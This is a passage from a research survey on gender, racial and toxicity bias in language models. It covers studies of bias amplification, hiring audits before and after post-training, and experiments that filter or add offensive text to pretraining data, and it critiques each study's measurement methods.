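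0.8^(1/0.7) / (0.8^(1/0.7) + 0.2^(1/0.7)) ≈ 88%.

If the corpus usually refers to nurses as "she" and the program always picks the likeliest word, every nurse in the generated text will be "she." The generated text is then more skewed than the corpus, even if the model learned the corpus frequency exactly.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested for amplification by comparing a model's writing with its training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents from Dolma, the corpus for an earlier 7-billion-weight Olmo model, and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write more than 3 million short texts about people in these occupations, from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]."

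In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones, and women's share was lower than in US labor statistics for most occupations. The base model's texts followed the corpus closely but were more skewed overall. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The average distance was 0.25 in the corpus, equivalent to a split of 75% to 25%, and 0.35 in the base model's texts, equivalent to 85% to 15%. It rose from 0.31 to 0.38 in engineering and architecture but fell from 0.08 to 0.02 in personal care and service.

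This apparent amplification could come from the study's measurements alone, because it measured the corpus and the model differently. The researchers counted gendered words in the corpus, but for the model they counted whole texts and discarded any that contained both male and female words.

A corpus might contain 100 passages about an occupation, 80 with a man as the main person and 20 with a woman. Each passage has four gendered words for its main person, and half of the passages in each group also have two for someone of the opposite sex. Men then account for 340 of the 500 gendered words, or 68%. Counting passages instead, and leaving out those that mention both sexes, gives 40 about men and 10 about women, so men's share is 80%. If the corpus were measured by words and a model's output by passages, a model that copied the corpus exactly would seem to have raised men's share by 12 points.

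The effect of sampling is also uncertain. Thaler and colleagues tried four ways of choosing words, including a temperature of 0.7, and report that the base model exaggerated the skew under all of them. One of the four left the probabilities unchanged, so sharpened probabilities can't be the whole explanation. They also found that the sampling method and type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But most of that variation comes from differences between occupations, so a change in temperature could shift every occupation by several percentage points and still explain very little of it.

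The study is therefore good evidence that a base model reproduces the skew in its corpus, but weaker evidence that the model adds to it. A fairer test would apply the same counting rule to both the corpus and the generated text.

### What post-training changes

The two post-trained models followed the corpus less closely. The first, which Thaler and colleagues call SFT, had further training on example answers that still mentioned men more than women (61% to 39%), but less so than most web text. The other, called Instruct, had additional training to favor answers with better ratings. Post-training had replaced much of the skew toward men with a skew toward women. Instruct overrepresented women in most occupations, and its average distance from an even split was 0.25, the same as in the corpus.

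Women's share was still lowest in traditionally male manual jobs, so the stereotypes had not disappeared. Post-training seems to have changed the overall number of women more than which jobs were most associated with them. The comparison with the base model is a little uneven because the base model completed unfinished sentences, while the other two answered questions.

Yahia and colleagues also found that stereotyped associations survive post-training. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score was 59.8% before post-training and 59.7% after. To see whether the model still processed these associations the same way, the researchers added random noise to the internal representation of a word such as "Italy," which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original internal values one place at a time and measured how much of the preference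 returned.

In three model families, largely the same places in the model mattered before and after post-training. Values copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own values. The strength of the preferences changed somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in Olmo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, though the decrease could be due to chance.

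Yahia and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. They measured which of two sentences has the higher probability under a model, while an assistant mostly writes its own text in response to requests. The large number of women in the Instruct model's texts suggests that an association can persist inside a model but have little influence on what it writes after post-training. Hiring decisions are even less like comparing sentence probabilities, so they need separate tests.

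### How models continue offensive text

The same mechanism applies to hate speech. Next-word training teaches a model what usually follows a given opening, and in the corpus a hateful opening usually leads to more hateful text. Such pages are rare, but the corpus is so large that it still contains plenty of hateful text to learn from. If 0.3% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are hateful, as the share of hateful pages suggests, that is about 45 billion tokens.

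Mendu and colleagues measured this with a test called HAVOC. They took 10,376 short passages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, cut each one in two, and had six base models continue the first part by 200 tokens. The models came from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. The researchers then labeled the continuations for the same five kinds of harm, using TTP, the GPT-4o prompt they had used to find toxic web pages.

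| Opening | Toxic result, any harm | Toxic result, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| Toxic | 76.2% | 64.8% |

Across all openings, 26.8% of the results were toxic, which implies that a little under a quarter of the openings were toxic. The rates were similar for all six models.

Mendu and colleagues chose many passages because of their connection to harmful subjects, and had a language model cut each one at the point most likely to lead to toxic text. A prompt could be harmless in itself and still come from the middle of an article against vaccines. The test shows that a base model can turn toxic without a toxic prompt, but the 12.3% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use or after a random web page.

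The 76.2% probably overstates how often the models wrote something toxic. TTP labeled each toxic opening together with its continuation, so a harmless continuation could count as toxic because of the opening. Even so, nearly a quarter of the combined texts received another label. In one example, the opening described a cruel prank with a fake pregnancy test, the model responded with a warning about the damage the prank could do, and TTP did not label the result toxic.

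HAVOC also can't show how much of this behavior comes from the toxic pages in the corpus. A model might produce some offensive text because of what it learned from news reports, novels and history books. To find out, researchers would have to compare these models with others trained on text filtered for toxicity.

### Does more web text mean more stereotypes?

If models learn stereotypes from web text, one might expect more harmful stereotypes in languages with more web text. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StereoTales* using stories from 23 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in ten languages. Each prompt gave a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as religion or income. The model had to make up everything else. Three language models then recorded the character's other traits in each of about 650,000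 stories.

Le Jeune and colleagues looked for traits that appeared together unusually often in generated text. Their main measure, lift, is the share of characters with the specified fact who have a trait, divided by the share of all characters who have that trait. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so their usual threshold, a lift of at least 2, is the same as a PMI of at least 1. This is in effect what Yahia and colleagues measured in corpora.

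Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 associations across all the models and languages, and had 247 people in the United Kingdom judge whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the raters considered harmful. For example, 12 of the 23 models disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. The researchers suggest that these shared associations come from similar pretraining data and similar post-training, but their study cannot separate the effects of the two.

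They then compared the number of harmful associations in each language with that language's share of Common Crawl pages. The rank correlation was only 0.18 (*p* = 0.63). Models produced 171 different harmful associations in Italian and 157 in Arabic, compared with 150 in English, which has far more web text. When the researchers counted an association once for every model that produced it, the correlation was 0.56 (*p* = 0.10). Neither correlation was statistically significant.

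This is limited evidence against the idea that more text in a language leads to more stereotypes. With only ten languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The raters may also have missed stereotypes that are familiar in India or the Arab world but not in Britain, and nobody outside the companies knows how much text in each language most of these models were trained on.

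The amount of text is the wrong measure for testing whether stereotypes come from the corpus. Doubling a corpus without changing its content doubles the number of times "nurse" appears with "she," but it also doubles every other count. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words stays the same, and so does the probability that minimizes the loss. A model would be expected to produce more stereotypes in a language with ten times as much text as another only if that text were also more stereotyped, or if the model had too little text in the other language to learn its associations.

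Other results from the same study better fit the idea that the associations come from the corpus. About half the time, a model that produced a harmful association did so in only one or two of the ten languages. The link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost entirely in languages spoken in developing countries, while an association about immigrants appeared in several Western European languages. Le Jeune and colleagues think the models learned these local stereotypes from text in each language. Testing that explanation would require measuring the associations in each language's training text and checking whether the same ones appear in the stories.

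## Does hiring bias in language models come from pretraining or from later training?

Experiments from 2026 only partly support the common view that a language model's biased hiring decisions come from the web text used in pretraining. An applicant's group usually affects the choices of post-trained models more than those of base models. The direction of the effect is often unexpected, since most of the post-trained models favor women and Black applicants. But some base models barely distinguish strong applicants from weak ones, so it is hard to know whether post-training creates these biases or makes existing ones visible.

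### The same models before and after post-training

The largest comparison is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). The researchers used public labor statistics to generate 100 applicants for each of 177 US occupations, and wrote a résumé for each applicant. Every résumé had eight versions that differed only in a block of text stating the applicant's gender, race (Black or White) and whether the applicant reported a disability. A model read a job description and the résumés of two different applicants, then chose one by answering "1" or "2." Each of 29 models made 70,800 such choices. Because the researchers knew every applicant's exact qualifications, they could estimate how much each qualification and each group label affected the odds of being chosen.

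The 20 post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled applicants 6% less often than others. These percentages are ratios, so 13% means the models would choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 53% of the time. The nine base models selected women only about 3% more often, Black applicants about 2% more often and disabled applicants about 3% less often.

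Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than nondisabled applicants, and women received 4% more than men. The racial gap varies between experiments, and a large experiment at Fortune 500 companies found a gap of only about 9%. The post-trained models instead favored Black applicants. Even the base models slightly favored them, so the base models were not simply copying employers' behavior.

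### Why small effects in base models can mislead

Qualifications explained almost none of the base models' choices (a pseudo-R² of about zero, compared with 0.29 after post-training). One base model needed so many attempts to produce a valid answer that the researchers excluded it. If a model answers mostly at random, nothing about the applicants, including their race and gender, can have much effect on its choices. A model that chose at random three-quarters of the time and favored women by 13% the rest of the time would appear to favor them by only about 3%.

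The table therefore compares the effect of each group label with the effect of a qualification, using the ten pairs of base and post-trained models that Wang and colleagues matched. Effects are in log odds, where a small value such as 0.03 means a change of about 3% in the odds. One year of work experience had an effect of 0.094 in the base models and 0.399 after post-training. Dividing a label's effect by the corresponding value and multiplying by 12 converts it into months of experience.

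| Applicants | Effect, base | Effect, post-trained | In months of experience, base | In months of experience, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black applicants | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled applicants | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large in log odds, and the penalty for disabled applicants two and a half times as large. But it also made the effect of work experience more than four times as large, so when measured in months of experience, the two advantages hardly changed and the disability penalty shrank. The advantages grew by between 10% and about 50% depending on which qualification they are measured against, while the disability penalty shrank against all of them.

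Both scales are useful. An employer that lets a post-trained model choose applicants gets the full 13% and 6% effects, however the model came to have those preferences. The relative scale is more informative about the source of the bias, and it gives much less support to the conclusion that post-training drives these effects. We would expect much of the increase if the base models already had similar preferences but seldom based their choices on anything in the résumés. The same figures would also result if post-training taught the models the task and the preferences together, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

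Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled applicants fare worst because post-training data discusses disability less than race or gender. They examined 110,295 safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose post-training data is fully public. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that advocated a group's equality, where disability was 40% less common than race and 34% less common than gender. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a comparison of three groups in one dataset is weak evidence for it. Adding examples about disability and repeating the post-training would test it properly.

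An average can also hide differences in how much credit models give different groups for the same qualification. The post-trained models gave more credit for general skills to women, Black applicants and disabled applicants than to others. When a résumé listed no work experience, the models became less favorable to women, and the penalty for disabled applicants rose from about 7% to 11%. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) likewise found minimal average discrimination against minorities by a language model, but the model weighed signs of productivity differently for different groups.

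### Names and graduation dates

Most real job applications don't state the applicant's race. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, therefore used names to suggest race and gender, and college graduation dates to suggest age. They tested ten models from ten developers, each before and after post-training, on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. The models again chose between two applicants. Each model judged every version of a comparison 20 times, with the order of the applicants reversed in half of the trials.

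These base models were better at the task. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in how often they chose an applicant, and 16.5% after post-training. Group labels explained 1.5% before post-training and 1.6% after, so here too post-training mostly made the models' choices depend more on qualifications. The two studies' measures of fit are not directly comparable, partly because averaging 20 answers removes much of the randomness. Bone and colleagues also used software that forced every answer into a valid format.

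Post-training changed the effects of race and gender little in most models. On average, it raised selection rates for Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, but a few models accounted for much of the increase. The base versions of Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4 chose Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than White applicants. Post-training nearly eliminated the gap in Gemma 3 and turned Granite 4's into a one-point advantage for Black applicants. Without these two models, the average change for Black applicants was close to zero.

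Gemma 3 and Granite 4 are the best evidence in these experiments for the common view that a model learns a prejudice in pretraining and later training suppresses it, but the other eight pairs show that this pattern is not typical.

Age followed the opposite pattern. Post-training made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose older applicants, with declines in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues traced this change in Olmo 3 to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's use of qualifications more than any other.

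The two may be connected. The researchers changed only the graduation date, so an older applicant had no more experience than a younger one. A model that had become better at reading résumés might mark down someone who graduated 30 years ago for having so little experience. That would still hurt people who had taken time away from work, but it is different from marking people down for their age. It may also explain why ChatGPT gave older applicants higher scores in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, where older applicants' résumés could include more experience.

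Post-training also made the models' choices more similar. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training, mostly because the models agreed more about qualifications. After post-training, the share averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An applicant rejected by one employer's model would therefore have a worse chance with other employers' models too.

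Having a person make the final decision may do little to reduce hiring bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose among five candidates after receiving AI recommendations. They generally followed the recommendations' racial preferences. When the bias was severe, their decisions were only slightly less biased than the AI's.

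### More women, but the same stereotypes

Post-training can make women appear more often in a model's texts without removing its occupational stereotypes, as Thaler, Köksal and colleagues found for an early Olmo model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tracked this stage by stage in Olmo 3. They had the 7-billion-parameter version write about people with a given occupation and education level, and recorded the person's gender in 9,600 stories. They tested the base model and the model after each of three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and training on tasks with checkable answers.

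The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model made 30% of engineers and 1% of carpenters women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise those shares to 57% and 3%. In the actual stories, women remained least likely to appear in the most male-dominated jobs, but the model overrepresented them in most other jobs compared with US labor statistics.

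The first increase is hard to interpret because the researchers gave the base model the opening of a first-person story to complete, but gave all the later versions an instruction. The differences among the later versions are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The supervised fine-tuning data does not explain the shift either. It contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men. Counting words, as researchers do with pretraining corpora, may not show what a model will learn from post-training data. A model could learn from examples about fairness to include more women even if those examples never mention a female engineer.

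Wang and colleagues' hiring data shows a similar pattern. In occupations with average pay and employment, the base models gave women no advantage in the most male jobs and about a 5% advantage in the most female ones. After post-training, the advantage was about 11% in the most male jobs and 15% in the most female ones, though the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. Post-training seems to have added about ten points across the whole range of jobs.

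This result also suggests that post-training did more than make the models less random. The effect of work experience became about four times as large. If post-training had only reduced randomness, the effect of an occupation's share of women should have grown by about the same factor, but it stayed roughly the same or fell. Most likely, post-training made the models respond more to everything in the résumé and also weakened occupational stereotypes relative to qualifications.

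These experiments are therefore consistent with Yahia and colleagues' finding that a model's preference for stereotyped sentences survives post-training, since the tests measure different things. A model can still assign a higher probability to "the nurse said she" than to "the nurse said he" and choose a woman for an engineering job. A debiasing method that succeeds on one test could fail on the other.

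### What a model's activations show

Some tests measure a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this with steering vectors in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* A steering vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding the vector to the activity while the model runs pushes the output toward one of the two sets, and a score measures how far the activity already points in that direction.

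Fuentes and Mueller used one set of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and another set by beginners to build a score for how much a model treats someone as an expert. The score rose when people said they worked in the field they were asking about, as it should. But it also changed when only their race, gender or income changed, and the direction varied by model. The smaller of two Gemma 2 models gave higher scores to White and Black people than to Hispanic and Asian people, while the larger one gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income people.

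The researchers put names suggesting different races and genders on 111 résumés for an information technology job and asked each model for a yes-or-no hiring decision. Adding the expertise vector raised the smaller Gemma model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%, so the vector does influence decisions. Without steering, however, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, even though the researchers found differences in the internal scores.

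A lenient test could produce this result. Llama 3, the third model, hired 95.3% of applicants, so a slightly lower internal estimate of an applicant's competence would rarely change its decision. The same difference might matter to an employer who ranked applicants and interviewed only the top few. With 111 résumés, the test could also have missed a gap of a few points, which is about the size of the effects in Wang and colleagues' study.

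However, the evidence for hidden bias is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. A caption beside the scores for professional questions reports no significant differences by race or gender, which conflicts with the main text. In Llama 3, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so something other than these scores must have determined most of its decisions. All three models had also been post-trained, and the experiment did not test their base versions, so it cannot show whether they learned these associations in pretraining or later.

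### How the test changes the result

Other audits have found bias in different directions, often in large part because of how the tests were designed. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi showed six open models each of the Indian job advertisements in their collection. The models had to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" for an interview, knowing only that the two were equally qualified. The researchers then reversed the order of the names.

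| Model | Women recommended, original order | Women recommended, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |

Ministral looks like the most sexist model in the group when the names are in their original order. Reversing them shows that its choices depended almost entirely on that order, and on average it had hardly any preference for men or women. According to the paper's abstract, most of the models tend to favor men, but three of the six favored women in both orders and only two favored men in both.

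The models also recommended men and women for different jobs. Llama 3.1 was more likely to recommend men for construction and women for personal care. To study this separately from each model's overall preference for men or women, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted the models' thresholds so that women received half of the recommendations. Gemma 2, which had recommended women most often, then had the most segregated results: 38% of the women would have had to change occupations to match the men's distribution. In most of the models, the jobs recommended to women also paid less, by about 9% in Llama 3.1 and 57% in Ministral.

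Wang and colleagues found the reverse for pay, with the advantage for women largest in high-wage occupations. The two studies differ in country, models and task, and it isn't clear which difference matters most, though the task is a plausible candidate. A model comparing two full résumés can base its choice on skills and experience, while a model given only "Mr." and "Ms." can use only gender, the order of the names and whatever the advertisement suggests about the job.

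Instructions also affect which candidates a model recommends. Llama 3.1 recommended the man 87% of the time when a job advertisement asked for a man, and the woman 90% of the time when it asked for a woman. The same model recommended women for 11% of jobs when told to adopt a disagreeable personality, and for more than 95% when told to adopt one very open to experience. An employer could therefore introduce a large bias with a prompt, whatever the model learned in training.

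Results can also depend on whether a test states a person's identity or only hints at it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) notes that models have become more even-handed when a prompt names a group, but can still show bias when the prompt only hints at one. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, also distinguish the explicit tests that models pass from the implicit associations they still have. This may be one reason post-training produced a clear advantage for Black applicants in Wang and colleagues' study, which stated race, but little consistent change in Bone and colleagues' study, which used names.

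Dialect is an especially indirect sign of race. In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models the same content in African American Language and in Standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American Language to less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases, though the prompts never mentioned race. An audit that changed only the race on a résumé would not have detected this bias.

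Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated part of the experiment with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decide whether the writer of a sentence was a software engineer or a janitor. It chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American Language and 8 of 15 in Standard American English. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on this task. The test used only 15 pairs of sentences, and not all of them are well matched (one of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't"). The result shows that at least one recent model still has dialect bias, but not how common that bias is across models.

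Results also change from one generation of models to the next. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT and the first LLaMA, both now more than three years old, consistently suggested low-paying jobs for Mexican workers and tended to recommend secretarial work to women. Even a minor update can have a large effect. Llama 3 recommended women for 73% of the Indian jobs, while Llama 3.1 recommended them for 41%. Many later audits found a shift toward favoring women, which could be an overcorrection. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* raises this possibility about an audit that changed only names and pronouns, and warns against treating such results as a fix for unfairness.

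### Biases that need no biased corpus

A model can also develop a hiring bias while it is in use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game first designed for people. The model acts as a consultant who fills jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, it chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and is then told whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

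The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Suppose the first Tufa hired as a doctor does well, as usually happens. The model then tends to hire another Tufa for the next job of that kind, who will probably do well too. Since the model seldom hires a Weki as a doctor, it gets little evidence that Wekis would do equally well. After 40 rounds, the groups have different occupations, and the model's record of successful hires seems to justify the split.

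To measure this, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

SI = log₂ 4 − *H*

Here *H* is the entropy of a group's hires across the four classes, averaged over groups and games. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if each group works in only one class. A group whose ten hires were split 7, 2, 1 and 0 among the classes would have a value of 0.84, and a split of 8, 2, 0 and 0 would give 1.28.

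Fair random hiring produced an average of 0.25, because small samples are never perfectly even. Human players averaged 0.84 and the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 1.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 1.79. Newer and larger models generally stratified more than their predecessors, although they tended to do better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias.

The groups that ended up in each class mostly varied from game to game. This is good evidence that the models learned the associations from feedback, because a stereotype from pretraining should have put the same group in the same jobs each time. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception, because its assignments were more consistent across games when it answered without reasoning first. The invented names or the order of the applicants may have influenced those assignments.

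The Tufa are an invented group, so the pretraining corpus held no stereotype about them for a filter to remove. Training may still have given the models their habit of repeating whatever worked before. That habit does not reduce the expected number of successful hires in this game, because it is the same for every possible assignment. The models were told only to maximize successful hires, and a segregated city satisfies that instruction as well as an integrated one. In a real company, the effect would depend on whether the model kept a record of past hires and received feedback on them, which the single-decision audits do not test.

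A different kind of bias can arise when applicants and employers both use AI. The University of Maryland (2026) describes research suggesting that a model may systematically prefer résumés it generated. An applicant who used a different chatbot from the employer's, or none at all, could then miss out on an interview.

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce stratification in their game. Having the models reason step by step helped only slightly, and raising the temperature to make their choices more random had no significant effect in three of the four models tested. Making diversity an explicit part of the goal worked most reliably. Employers can do that without retraining a model, but they have to decide how to weigh diversity against other goals, and US law may limit their use of race or gender in individual hiring decisions.

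## Does removing offensive text before training make a model less offensive?

Removing offensive text from a pretraining corpus makes a base model write less of it. Heavy filtering also makes the model worse at predicting text by and about minority groups, and probably worse at recognizing toxicity. It is less clear that filtering makes the finished assistant less offensive, because some models trained on offensive text were easier to correct afterward.

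### Early filtering experiments

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. They scored every document with Perspective API and deleted those above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They then gave the models openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 pieces of English web text, and had them write 25 short continuations of each.

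The unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the non-toxic openings. The share was 28% with the mildest filter and 17% with the strictest. For toxic openings, the shares were 87%, 63% and 41%. (If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, the results for non-toxic openings would mean that about 2.3% of the unfiltered model's continuations were toxic, and about 0.7% with the strictest filter.) This is good evidence that toxic pages in a corpus cause some of a base model's toxic output, which Mendu and colleagues' HAVOC test could not establish.

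The filters deleted a lot of harmless text to achieve this. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, but the mildest filter deleted 15% of the corpus and the strictest deleted 78%. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted web text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the models' output, which could exaggerate the improvement. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but after strong detoxification, they disagreed with most of Perspective's "likely toxic" ratings. Of the most strongly detoxified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay." Lowering the scores further might mostly teach the model not to mention gay people.

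Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about or by some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse at predicting text about the women. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also worsened them more for tweets in African American Language than for White-aligned tweets, which the unfiltered model already predicted better.

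In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar drawback to detoxifying GPT-2 after training. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a higher figure means worse predictions. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity while it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

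Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the biased toxicity labels that Sap and colleagues documented. Correcting a model after training therefore does not avoid the problem if the correction relies on the same labels.

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) tried a filter that needs no toxicity labels. A researcher writes a "trigger phrase" that expresses a view to be removed, such as a white supremacist slogan. A language model then calculates the probability that the phrase would follow an excerpt from the start of each document, and the filter deletes documents for which this probability is high. In principle, this can catch a racist essay that contains no slurs. Perspective had not flagged most of the text that the filter removed.

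Models trained on the filtered text had lower maximum toxicity scores than models trained on unfiltered text or text filtered only with a word list. But when 11 people checked a sample, they judged only 9.4% of the documents marked for deletion to be harmful. They judged that another 5.9% discussed or opposed hateful views and 83.2% were harmless. Phrases about politics were also more reliable for finding harmful text than phrases about sexism or homophobia. The filter also misses hateful passages late in long documents.

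### Toxicity filters and quality filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Their copy of C4 had not been filtered with the usual word list, so they could test the list separately. They measured toxic output much as Welbl and colleagues had. To measure how well each model recognizes toxicity, they trained it further to detect toxic text and averaged its results on four tests of hateful or offensive text.

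| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | – |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | 31.8% | −1.8% |
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | 49.6% | +1.4% |
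| Quality filter, threshold 0.9 | 73.3% | 44.8% | +1.2% |
| Highest-quality documents removed | 73.3% | 44.3% | −0.9% |

Stricter toxicity filtering made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it. The reduction in toxic output was large and consistent, and it also appeared in models trained on the Pile. The smaller changes in recognition are doubtful because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by about two points on some tests. The 5.2% drop in recognition is harder to attribute to chance. On the most difficult test, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

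C4's word list reduced toxic output almost as much as the classifier did when each removed between a fifth and a quarter of the data. The choice between them has more effect on whose writing the filter deletes by mistake.

Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on ordinary question answering, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest threshold. Training on less text may explain some of that decline, but it can't be the only cause, because the quality filters removed up to 54% of the data and still raised the average score slightly.

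The quality filters also increased toxic output, by two to four points on non-toxic prompts. This is plausible because discarding harmless junk can raise the toxic share of what remains, as with the hateful pages in FineWeb. These filters also favor text that resembles books. In the Pile, the book collections scored high on quality but had the most profanity and sexual content, and removing them reduced toxic output by 6.2%.

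This explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality documents from C4 increased toxic output by almost as much as removing the lowest-quality ones. Longpre and colleagues also found little difference in average toxicity between C4's high- and low-quality documents. Toxic writing may be most common in the middle of the quality scale, between advertisements and encyclopedia articles, in which case deleting text from either end would concentrate it. Chance could also explain some of the increase, since the researchers trained only one model per filter. The safer conclusion is that quality filtering does not reduce toxic output.

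### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added offensive text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each level.

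The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The main one was a form of steering. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component that passes information between words. They chose 30 heads whose classifiers worked well and pushed the activity of those heads away from the toxic direction. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

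The table gives the toxicity of the models' writing on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Training text | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
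| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic, as expected from the filtering experiments. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both tests, at almost the same loss. This advantage was less consistent with more steering. The 4chan model with medium steering had a similar loss to the C4 model with strong steering, but did better only on ToxiGen. The 4chan model also did better on both tests after DPO, but only slightly better after ordinary training on example answers.

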